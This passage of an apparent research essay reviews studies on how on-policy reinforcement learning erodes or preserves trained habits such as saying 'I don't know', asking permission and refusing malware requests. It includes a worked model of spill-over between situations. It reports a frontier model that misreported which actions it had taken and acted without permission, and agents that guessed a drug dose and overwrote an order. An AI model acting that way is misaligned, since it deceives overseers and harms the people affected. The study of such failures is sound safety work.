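The clearest on-policy measurement of a safe response that loses reward comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on 40,007 competition problems using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method. Two of the models were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two were not (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B).

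Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" received 0.

Shi and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of questions without answers:

- 600 maths word problems that people had labelled unanswerable
- 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located
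- 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact, and that people had then checked

Before training, all four models answered "I don't know" fairly rarely, with average rates between 0 and 0.2. After training, the rate was lower for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08 on the word problems, and the largest drops exceeded 80%.

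In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. The table shows the rate of "I don't know" first after standard training, then after training on the mix.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
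| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Standard training contained none of these added unanswerable problems. All its problems had answers, so saying "I don't know" lost whatever reward an attempt would have earned, and training suppressed it. Abstaining on unanswerable questions, where it was the right response, was an untouched behaviour, but it also disappeared through spill-over from the suppression of abstaining on solvable problems.

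The conditions favoured rapid loss of the habit of abstaining. The instruction came with every problem, so the models had to choose between answering and abstaining in every rollout. The habit was also weak to begin with, so they constantly tried answering instead.

A response counted as abstaining only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the answer box, so a model that noted the missing information in its reasoning and then boxed a guess counted as answering. Some of the drop could therefore be a change in how the models finished their answers, though a user who reads only the final answer would be misled either way.

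### What does it cost to pay for abstaining?

The 10% mix lowered accuracy a little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on grade-school problems and from 0.57 to 0.50 on 40 competition questions, but did not change on a standard set of 500 problems. The average loss over the five answerable sets was about 3.6 percentage points. The largest loss for any model was 10 points, on the 40 competition questions.

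Part of that loss may come from flawed training problems. Shi and colleagues checked 300 of the problems o3-mini had altered by hand and judged 87% correct, though the two checkers agreed only moderately. Some of the remaining 13% may still have had answers, in which case training rewarded the model for giving up on them.

If a model had only a single overall tendency to abstain, abstaining on the mix would gain 1 on a tenth of the problems and lose q on the other nine-tenths, so training would still push the tendency down whenever q is above 0.11. Qwen2.5-7B scored above 0.2 on every answerable test set, yet it recovered strongly at 10%, so it must have learned to separate solvable from unsolvable problems, at least in mathematics.

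The evidence for factual questions is weaker. Shi and colleagues take the jump to 0.99 on unanswerable factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but all five answerable test sets were in mathematics or closely related subjects. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that wasn't a maths problem would have scored just as well.

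A mix with only 1% unanswerable problems barely helped, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30%. The visit rate roughly predicts this, since a model that almost never abstains will rarely produce the rewarded response on a problem it rarely sees. Very large shares lowered accuracy. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25.

Several papers from 2026 adjust the reward instead of the mix. *Knowing When to Quit* gives abstention a fixed reward between 0 and 1 and uses its size to control how often the model abstains. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a fixed reward r makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below r. The paper also leaves the abstention choice out of the KL penalty, so the penalty no longer holds the abstention rate near its starting value.

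A single reward for abstaining suits some questions better than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, therefore gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. It then lowers the reward if the model abstains too often across the batch, and raises it if the model abstains too rarely. Without such a correction, a large reward could teach the model to abstain on everything.

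In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model on unanswerable questions both for abstaining and for correctly naming the missing information, so a stock refusal doesn't earn the full reward. Their three-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and largely kept its performance on answerable ones.

Supervised training on abstention and rewards for abstaining can work together. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such training, applied carefully before reinforcement learning, can make models abstain in more of the cases where they should. It also finds that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

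### A safety habit that mostly survived

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a very different result for tool-using agents. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests with something missing or risky in them, so refusing outright is rarely the best response.

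None of the 19 open-weight models Plaut tried was safe to begin with, though he had expected to find safe agents and watch helpfulness training make them unsafe. All of the models had what he calls a "bias for action", typically acting at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the right action was.

In one task, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of the diabetes drug metformin without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order. It scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked which dose the user wanted and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

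Plaut therefore had to seed the safe behaviour himself. He trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters first on safety and then on helpfulness, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO works from a fixed set of paired responses and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. To measure how much of the first stage survived, he defined

persistence = [Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

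where S means safety training only, H means helpfulness training only, and S, H means safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that safety training alone gives a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, and the sequence gives 2.3. Persistence is then 0.8/1.0, or 80%. A value of 0 means that the second stage wiped out the first, and a value of 1 means that it took nothing away.

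When Plaut trained models on safety first and helpfulness second, an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted. The lowest figure for any model was 64%, and one model was slightly above 100%, probably because of noise. When the order was reversed, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted in one setting and 4% in another.

We can put Shi and colleagues' result on a similar scale. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the word problems fell from 0.30 to 0.08. That is a persistence of 27% if a model without the habit would have scored zero, and less if it would have scored higher.

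### Why did the two results differ?

The agent gives up different amounts of reward for the two habits. In the maths experiment, abstaining earned no reward, while an attempt often earned some. In ToolEmu, the amount depends on how the agent stays safe, as Plaut's typical scores show.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Spots what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
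| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Gathers information with tools, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

Refusing loses all three helpfulness points, asking loses one, and investigating before acting loses none. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated across all the attempts in the training data (R² = 0.01), so preferring the more helpful attempts didn't, on average, mean preferring the less safe ones.

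How Plaut built the training pairs may have protected asking even further. He kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, so an attempt that scored 2 for helpfulness couldn't lose to one that scored 3. It could only appear as the preferred half of a pair, against an attempt that scored 0. So if asking typically scored 2, the helpfulness stage contained almost no examples that counted against it. The safety stage did contain examples that counted against acting unsafely, because asking scored 2 or 3 points higher there.

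This would explain why safety training moved the models a long way, why helpfulness training moved them back only slightly, and why helpfulness survived so poorly when the order was reversed. It is an inference from typical scores that Plaut didn't test. Repeating the experiment with a minimum gap of 1 would test it.

On-policy training with the same helpfulness score would have no such filter. If seven rollouts in a group of eight act directly and score 3, and one asks and scores 2, standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and gives the one that asked an advantage of about −2.6. Training would then suppress asking, even though asking survived under the same scores in Plaut's experiment.

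On-policy data could also help preserve the habit of asking. Plaut's pairs came from attempts by 27 models, including two compressed variants, so the model was trained on many attempts that acted straight away, even if it would rarely have done so itself. In on-policy training, an agent that asks 99% of the time seldom acts without asking, so it loses the habit more slowly. We can't predict which effect would be stronger without knowing how firmly the warm start had established the habit.

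Plaut argues that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can't explain why safety persisted. During helpfulness training, he penalised each model for moving away from its safety-trained version, which should help to preserve safety. But safety training used the same kind of penalty and still changed the models much more. Average safety persistence was also 84% at both penalty strengths he tested, one half the other. If the penalty were the main cause, persistence should have been lower at the weaker strength.

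One of Plaut's findings fits this pattern less well. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in the data, but training produced a tradeoff between them. When he plotted each model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, the points fell near a downward line with an R² of 0.77. Even models trained on both scores at once fell on the line, though the data contained attempts that scored well on both.

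The first figure compares individual attempts by many models, some much stronger than the four Plaut trained, while the second compares the average behaviour of those four after training. A small model may learn to stop and ask more easily than it learns to investigate and then act, in which case it loses reward that the best attempts in its training data did not lose. Plaut leaves the cause open. A forecast of how much reward a habit loses in a training run therefore has to use rollouts from the model being trained, because stronger models may behave safely without losing reward even when that model cannot.

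Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak, in which case almost any behaviour would have survived it. He used one benchmark and trained only small adapters added to each model. The two studies also differ in algorithm, models, tasks and habit, so the size of the reward difference is only the most plausible explanation for the gap between 84% and 27%. The direct test would be to train Plaut's safety-trained agents on-policy with helpfulness as the reward.

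### Agent habits with a known price

Nobody appears to have published that test, or a similar one for our example coding agent's other habits. A suitable experiment would instil a habit such as asking permission, reporting failure or keeping to scope, measure how much reward the agent loses each time it acts on the habit, and then track the habit through on-policy training. The closest published work is Murphy and Saenz's small clinical study, in which a known reward penalty per question weakened a previously instilled habit of careful questioning.

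*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) provides a small-scale demonstration outside language models. Galozy trained small networks with memory on a task in which an early clue shows which of two actions will be right later. At first, each action was right equally often, and the networks learned to act on the clue. Galozy then continued on-policy training with one action right in 98% of episodes. Reward in those episodes stayed stable, but the networks came to rely less on the clue, and they did worse once the rare case became common.

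Here the established habit still paid off in the rare case. Galozy proves a condition under which training erodes it anyway. Let k be the least strength with which updates from the common case push towards ignoring the clue, and L the greatest strength of updates from the rare case. If the rare case makes up a share δ of training, erosion is certain, at least locally, when

δ < k/(k + L)

With δ = 0.02, this holds as long as L is less than 49 times k. We can't tell from this condition how often common-case updates push that way in practice, and a network with a few memory cells is very different from a coding agent. But the experiment shows that a developer can't rely on a steady reward curve to show that a rarely needed habit is intact.

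Public evidence from frontier models is only suggestive. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it proceeded without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

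*OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that the model had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off to the Journal between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". We would expect this pattern if training had rewarded finishing tasks and penalised stopping to ask, but a change in the training data, the tasks, or the way OpenAI ran its tests could also explain it.

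No public evidence found so far links the failures to reward pressure, and OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

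## How well do behaviours survive when their triggers never come up in training?

The habits in the last section appeared in rollouts and lowered the agent's reward. But ordinary coding tasks never call for our coding agent to refuse to write malware, so only spill-over from other updates can change that refusal. We have to find out by experiment how much of it survives.

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task. Researchers train a model on one task and then retest it on others, which mostly measure general skills and only occasionally refusals.

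### Reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they used both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then retested the language models on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

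A model trained gently with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning learns little and forgets little, so comparing one run of each could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, scores on earlier tasks stayed nearly unchanged under GRPO but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in maths, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in those scores.

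In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The supervised examples were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models.

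| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
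| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In five of the six GRPO runs, the other tasks lost at most 0.2 points on average (a negative loss is a slight improvement). Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary conversation. The Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, never after supervised training on Countdown, and 42.0% of the time after GRPO.

Each average loss covers five tasks, two of which are safety tests (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest). The averages are still weak evidence about safety, because an improvement in maths could hide a loss of refusals.

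These comparisons suggest that if a developer trains a refusal into a model and then runs another round of imitation training on coding examples, the refusal may weaken more in that round than in the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task:

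average over new-task prompts of KL(starting model ‖ trained model)

A developer can compute KL divergence without knowing which old behaviours to test. Shenfeld and colleagues report that in a toy experiment, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). They trained a small network to classify pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, which made it worse at classifying clothes. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

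Their explanation for the smaller KL divergence starts with where the training data comes from. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by a short method 30% of the time, and correctly by a long method 10% of the time. If we discard the wrong answers and keep the proportions of the rest, the short method gets 75% and the long one 25%. Of all the ways to be always right, this is the closest to the starting model, with a KL divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.92. Supervised examples that always use the long method would also lead to perfect accuracy, but they would pull the model towards 100% long answers, at a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30.

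Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training ends at the closest always-correct model if rewards are pass/fail and the set of models the network can represent has a convenient shape. Real networks don't meet the second condition exactly. The proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, with the trained model first, but in the toy experiment this version predicted forgetting almost as well (R² of 0.93).

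GRPO differs from imitation in two ways that might explain the result. It trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes down the bad ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| Objective | Whose answers? | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own, sampled as it trains | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | The model's own, sampled as it trains | No | Low |
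| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed dataset | No | High |
| SimPO (a method that compares good and bad answers) | A fixed dataset | Yes | High |

So the protection came with the model's own answers, with or without the negative examples.

In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct labels lay closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. On this evidence, ending up at a solution close to the starting model protects old behaviour, and sampling from the model is one convenient way to get there.

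### One peak or several

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the starting model's distribution. They simulated a model as a bell curve that initially covers its old knowledge and must also cover a new task. With a single curve, the on-policy method forgot slightly more than imitation, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64, because the only curve had to move. They then gave the model two curves, one over the old knowledge and a spare one nearer the new task. The on-policy method moved the spare curve and left the other largely alone, while imitation pulled probability away from the old knowledge and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

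Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are closer to the second case. That seems plausible for refusing malware requests, if the model's pattern for refusing is separate from its patterns for fixing bugs. It is less clear for a habit that depends on a general tendency, such as how readily the model does whatever the user asks, since training on coding tasks might shift that tendency. In the simulation, the on-policy method began to forget too when they moved the new task further from the spare curve, a limit that matters for long training runs.

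Experiments on real models also tested other possible causes of the low forgetting. Removing the KL penalty barely changed forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little in most runs.

The timing of the samples mattered more. In one supervised variant, Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers, all sampled before training began, and it still forgot a lot. When they sampled fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task.

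Their results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' KL rule only loosely. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27). For example, the one-billion-parameter Llama moved by a KL divergence of 70.6 under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere. The same model moved by only 39.3 when it trained on its own earlier answers to knowledge questions, but lost 34.6 points. A developer can use KL divergence to compare two runs on the same task, but a low value does not guarantee that old behaviour is intact.

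### Is it the rollouts or the learning rate?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in many ways, so it is hard to attribute a difference in their results to any one of them. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of the rollouts' source by using *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can write the text the student learns from, and everything else can stay the same.

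One study compared training on text written by the student (on-policy) with training on text written by the teacher, distilling eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers into one-billion-parameter students. It covered medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with three seeds per setting, and repeated the comparison with Qwen models. On-policy text had no consistent advantage. The best accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text.

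Learning rate affected forgetting much more than which model wrote the training text. At a rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. On Countdown, the students that learned from the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every learning rate.

When the training objective penalised students for missing tokens to which the teacher assigned high probability, they learned the new tasks about as well at the lower rate as at the higher one, and at the lower rate they kept their old skills.

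In these distillation experiments, on-policy text alone did not protect old behaviour. The experiments are weaker evidence about learning from rewards, for two reasons.

- The teacher fixes the target. Shenfeld and colleagues' argument is about which of many correct solutions a model ends up at, and a pass/fail reward leaves that choice open. In distillation, the teacher has already made it, so there is less for on-policy sampling to influence.
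- The teacher's signal is much denser. A student gets a full set of target probabilities for every token, while GRPO gives a whole rollout one advantage, which is often zero.

The students were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their reasoning ran to at most 2,000 tokens. A coding agent's rollout can be far longer.

Learning rate doesn't fully explain Chen and colleagues' results either. They list one learning rate for each model, with no separate rate for GRPO, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama still lost 38.5 points after supervised training on general knowledge. When they lowered the rate for supervised training on the model's own answers, the model forgot less but no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, whereas Piskorz and colleagues' students did. I put some weight on both explanations, that reward-based training tends to find nearby solutions and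 that a high enough learning rate can wipe out old behaviour anyway.

The learning rate probably affects how well even untouched behaviours survive, because larger updates for the new task also disturb the weights those behaviours use.

Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy text helped to preserve one habit, writing in English. When they told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish too. The exception, which kept writing in English, was a student trained on its own text with an objective that mainly penalised tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability. Perhaps the teacher still assigned a reasonable probability to English when the text had begun in English. The choice of language comes up in every rollout, so this habit wasn't untouched, but it survived because the training signal didn't strongly penalise it.

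### Do refusals survive training on maths and code?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared six models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check), each with the model it started from. Five were trained on maths and one on code. For contrast, they also tested two public models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other teams had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

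The test used 1,418 prompts from five benchmarks, covering hate speech, contentious topics, physical danger and other harmful requests. One classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. Across all comparisons, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points and left the score almost unchanged (−0.02). Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83.

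The pooled figure for reinforcement learning combines models that had learned to refuse with models that had not. The table separates them. It weights each benchmark equally, so its numbers differ somewhat from the pooled ones.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.5% | 10.2% |
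| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 56.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 56.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.5% | 21.2% |
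| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.5% | 34.9% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests harmfully before training and so had little safety to lose. The three runs that started from instruction-tuned models are the best test of whether a seeded refusal survives. In these runs, refusal mostly survived but did not improve. Harmful responses rose by about one point, which is within sampling error, though on the largest benchmark the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

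The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is large, but the training method may not explain all of it. The two supervised models didn't learn from the problems used for reinforcement learning, and their data may have differed in length, style and difficulty. A matched comparison would train the same model on the same problems by both methods, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for general skills.

### Were harmful requests absent from the training?

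Cho and colleagues' experiment tests an untouched behaviour only if no harmful requests came up in training. They say in one place that their own models trained on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and in another that they trained on MATH (competition problems). Neither dataset is likely to include requests for hate speech. The code model trained on programming problems with checkable answers. The visit rate was therefore probably zero or close to it, but this is an inference from the dataset names, since Cho and colleagues don't report searching the data for harmful requests.

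Refusal could still have eroded through spill-over, as "I don't know" did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. What the rollouts contained may explain why refusal mostly survived while "I don't know" mostly disappeared. Shi and colleagues' prompts always offered the option of abstaining, so training had abstentions to penalise. A model has no reason to refuse an ordinary maths problem on safety grounds, and if no rollout contains a refusal, training has none to penalise. Nobody has tested this explanation.

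The test format strengthens the evidence a little. Cho and colleagues tested the models with harmful requests in the same minimal format they used to train their own models, including an opening phrase that prompts step-by-step reasoning, so the test had a good chance of revealing any change that training had tied to this format.

However, the test didn't cover agents. Answering a harmful question in one turn is different from working on a coding task whose purpose gradually becomes clear. Training without harmful requests did weaken refusals in some cases, including search agents.

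### What the safety proof assumes

Cho and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged. They treat each response as following one of a finite number of paths, and assume that the path fixes both the response's chance of success and its chance of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each path a probability proportional to

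starting probability × exp(success rate / β)

If we call the exponential factor w, the safety rate then changes by

covariance of safety and w / average of w

where both quantities are measured under the starting model. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

When a malware request never comes up in training, no path earns any reward, so w is the same for every path and the covariance is zero. Like the two-action model, the formula treats each situation separately, so it leaves out spill-over. The proof therefore doesn't explain why real models' refusals survived training on maths.

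The formula is more informative about suppressed behaviours, for which independence fails. Suppose training includes requests for malware that must pass tests. The starting model refuses 95% of them, for a reward of 0, and complies with 5%, for a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the factor w is 1 for refusing and e¹⁰, about 22,000, for complying. The best policy therefore refuses less than 0.1% of these requests.

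Cho and colleagues give a fallback limit on how much safety can change when independence fails. In this example the limit is about 4.4, which rules nothing out because a rate can't change by more than 1.

### Few changed weights

If reinforcement learning changed only a few weights, it might miss the ones a refusal depends on. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the stored weights of public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of them unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

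Different training runs also tended to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For a typical pair of runs, about 58% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, while chance would give roughly 43%. The weights that contribute most to each layer's main directions were less likely to change. Zhu and colleagues found similar patterns in agents trained for web research, software engineering and online shopping.

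Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes can be lost. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise format and got the same performance with no sparsity. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, 85% to 90% of weights stayed almost the same at the lower learning rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one. These shares differed little between on-policy and teacher-written text.

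In the sparsest case in Zhu and colleagues' survey, 92% of a 30-billion-parameter model was unchanged, but about 2.5 billion parameters did change, which leaves a lot of room for behaviour to change too. The amount of weight change is also a weak guide to behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, three measures of weight change predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58, and some models forgot after their weights had changed very little.

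### Few changed tokens

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs rather than its weights. The team took maths solutions written by trained models and, at each position, compared the trained and starting models' probabilities for the next token. These were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for another version trained with GRPO under tighter constraints.

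The team then swapped tokens between models. The starting model solved about 8% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When about 4% of the tokens, some 38 per solution, came from the GRPO-trained model instead, accuracy rose above 25%, matching the trained model's own level. Accuracy fell back to about 8% when the starting model supplied about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's solutions.

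Whether a model refuses may depend on very few tokens. Suppose its reply to a malware request is 300 tokens long, and the first token largely determines whether it refuses. If training lowers the probability of a refusing first token from 95% to 60% and leaves the other 299 positions unchanged, the model complies about eight times as often.

The changes that the Qwen Pilot Team measured were largest, on average, near the start of the response, where a model also usually commits to refusing or helping. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's preferred token was usually already among the starting model's top three. A model that refuses 95% of the time may well have a compliant opening as its second choice, in which case training would only need to reorder existing options to make it comply. The team studied reasoning problems, not safety, so this is only a reason for caution.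 A developer could check whether refusals are affected by comparing the starting and trained models' probabilities for the first few tokens of their replies to harmful requests.

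## Why can a behaviour change although its trigger never comes up?

An update made while an agent fixes a bug changes weights that the agent uses for everything it does, so it also changes, at least slightly, how the agent would answer a request for malware. This spill-over probably explains why Shi and colleagues' models largely stopped saying "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, but it barely changed the refusals of Cho and colleagues' instruction-tuned models.

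### How an update reaches a situation the agent never met

In the two-action model, each situation had its own parameters. Here, situations share them. The log-odds of the safe action in situation s is z_s, and its gradient g_s lists how fast z_s changes as each weight increases. On-policy training multiplies g_s for each situation it visits by the visit rate v_s, by p_s(1−p_s) and by the reward difference D_s, then moves the weights in the direction of the sum of these products.

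To find the effect in some other situation x, we multiply the change in each weight by how strongly z_x depends on that weight, then add up the products:

change in z_x ≈ η × sum over visited situations s of [v_s × p_s(1−p_s) × D_s × (g_x · g_s)]

Here η is the learning rate and g_x · g_s is the dot product of the two gradients, which measures how similar they are. It is positive when weight changes that favour the safe action in one situation also favour it in the other, zero when the two situations depend on different weights, and negative when changes that favour the safe action in one situation make it less likely in the other. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small updates, but the gradients change over a long run.

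If the agent visits x, the sum includes a term for x, with the dot product g_x · g_x. In the two-action model, that product was 2 and all the others were zero, so the sum reduces to the earlier rate. If the agent never visits x, the term for x disappears and the others remain.

None of those other terms contains the reward difference at x. Training can therefore weaken a refusal that would have received full reward if the trigger had come up, and no update corrects this until the trigger appears.

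### Asking about deletions and refusing malware

Suppose our coding agent asks before deleting files 80% of the time and refuses 95% of malware requests. Training includes file deletions but no malware requests, and nobody answers the agent's questions.

Suppose each log-odds is the sum of a weight specific to its situation and a weight shared by both situations, which we can think of as general caution. The deletion gradient then has a 1 for its own weight and a 1 for the shared weight, so its dot product with itself is 2. Its dot product with the malware gradient is 1, because the two gradients overlap only in the shared weight. Whenever training shifts the log-odds of asking, the log-odds of refusing therefore shift half as far.

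Now training lowers the rate of asking from 80% to 20%, a fall of 2.77 in log-odds. The log-odds of refusing fall by 1.39, from 2.94 to 1.56, and the refusal rate drops from 95% to 83%. The agent complies with malware requests more than three times as often, even though training included no such requests.

With a different dot product or a different reward, refusals can stay where they were or become more common.

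| Change in asking during training | Dot product of the two gradients | Malware refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 80% to 20% | 1 | 83% |
| Falls from 80% to 20% | 0 | 95% |
| Falls from 80% to 20% | −1 | 99% |
| Rises from 80% to 95% | 1 | 98% |

The dot product could be negative if the shared weight controlled brevity. An agent that learns to waste fewer turns asks fewer questions, and a short refusal is also the quickest reply to a malware request. The last row describes a run in which someone answers the agent's questions and asking increases its reward.

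A real agent meets thousands of different kinds of situations. Each ordinary bug fix may barely change the behaviour, but small changes in the same direction add up over a long run, while changes in opposite directions cancel. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the gradients for abstaining on solvable and unsolvable problems were probably very similar, because both responses use the same words after the same instruction. This is inferred from the prompts, not from measured gradients.

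### Skills that disappear before the agent needs them

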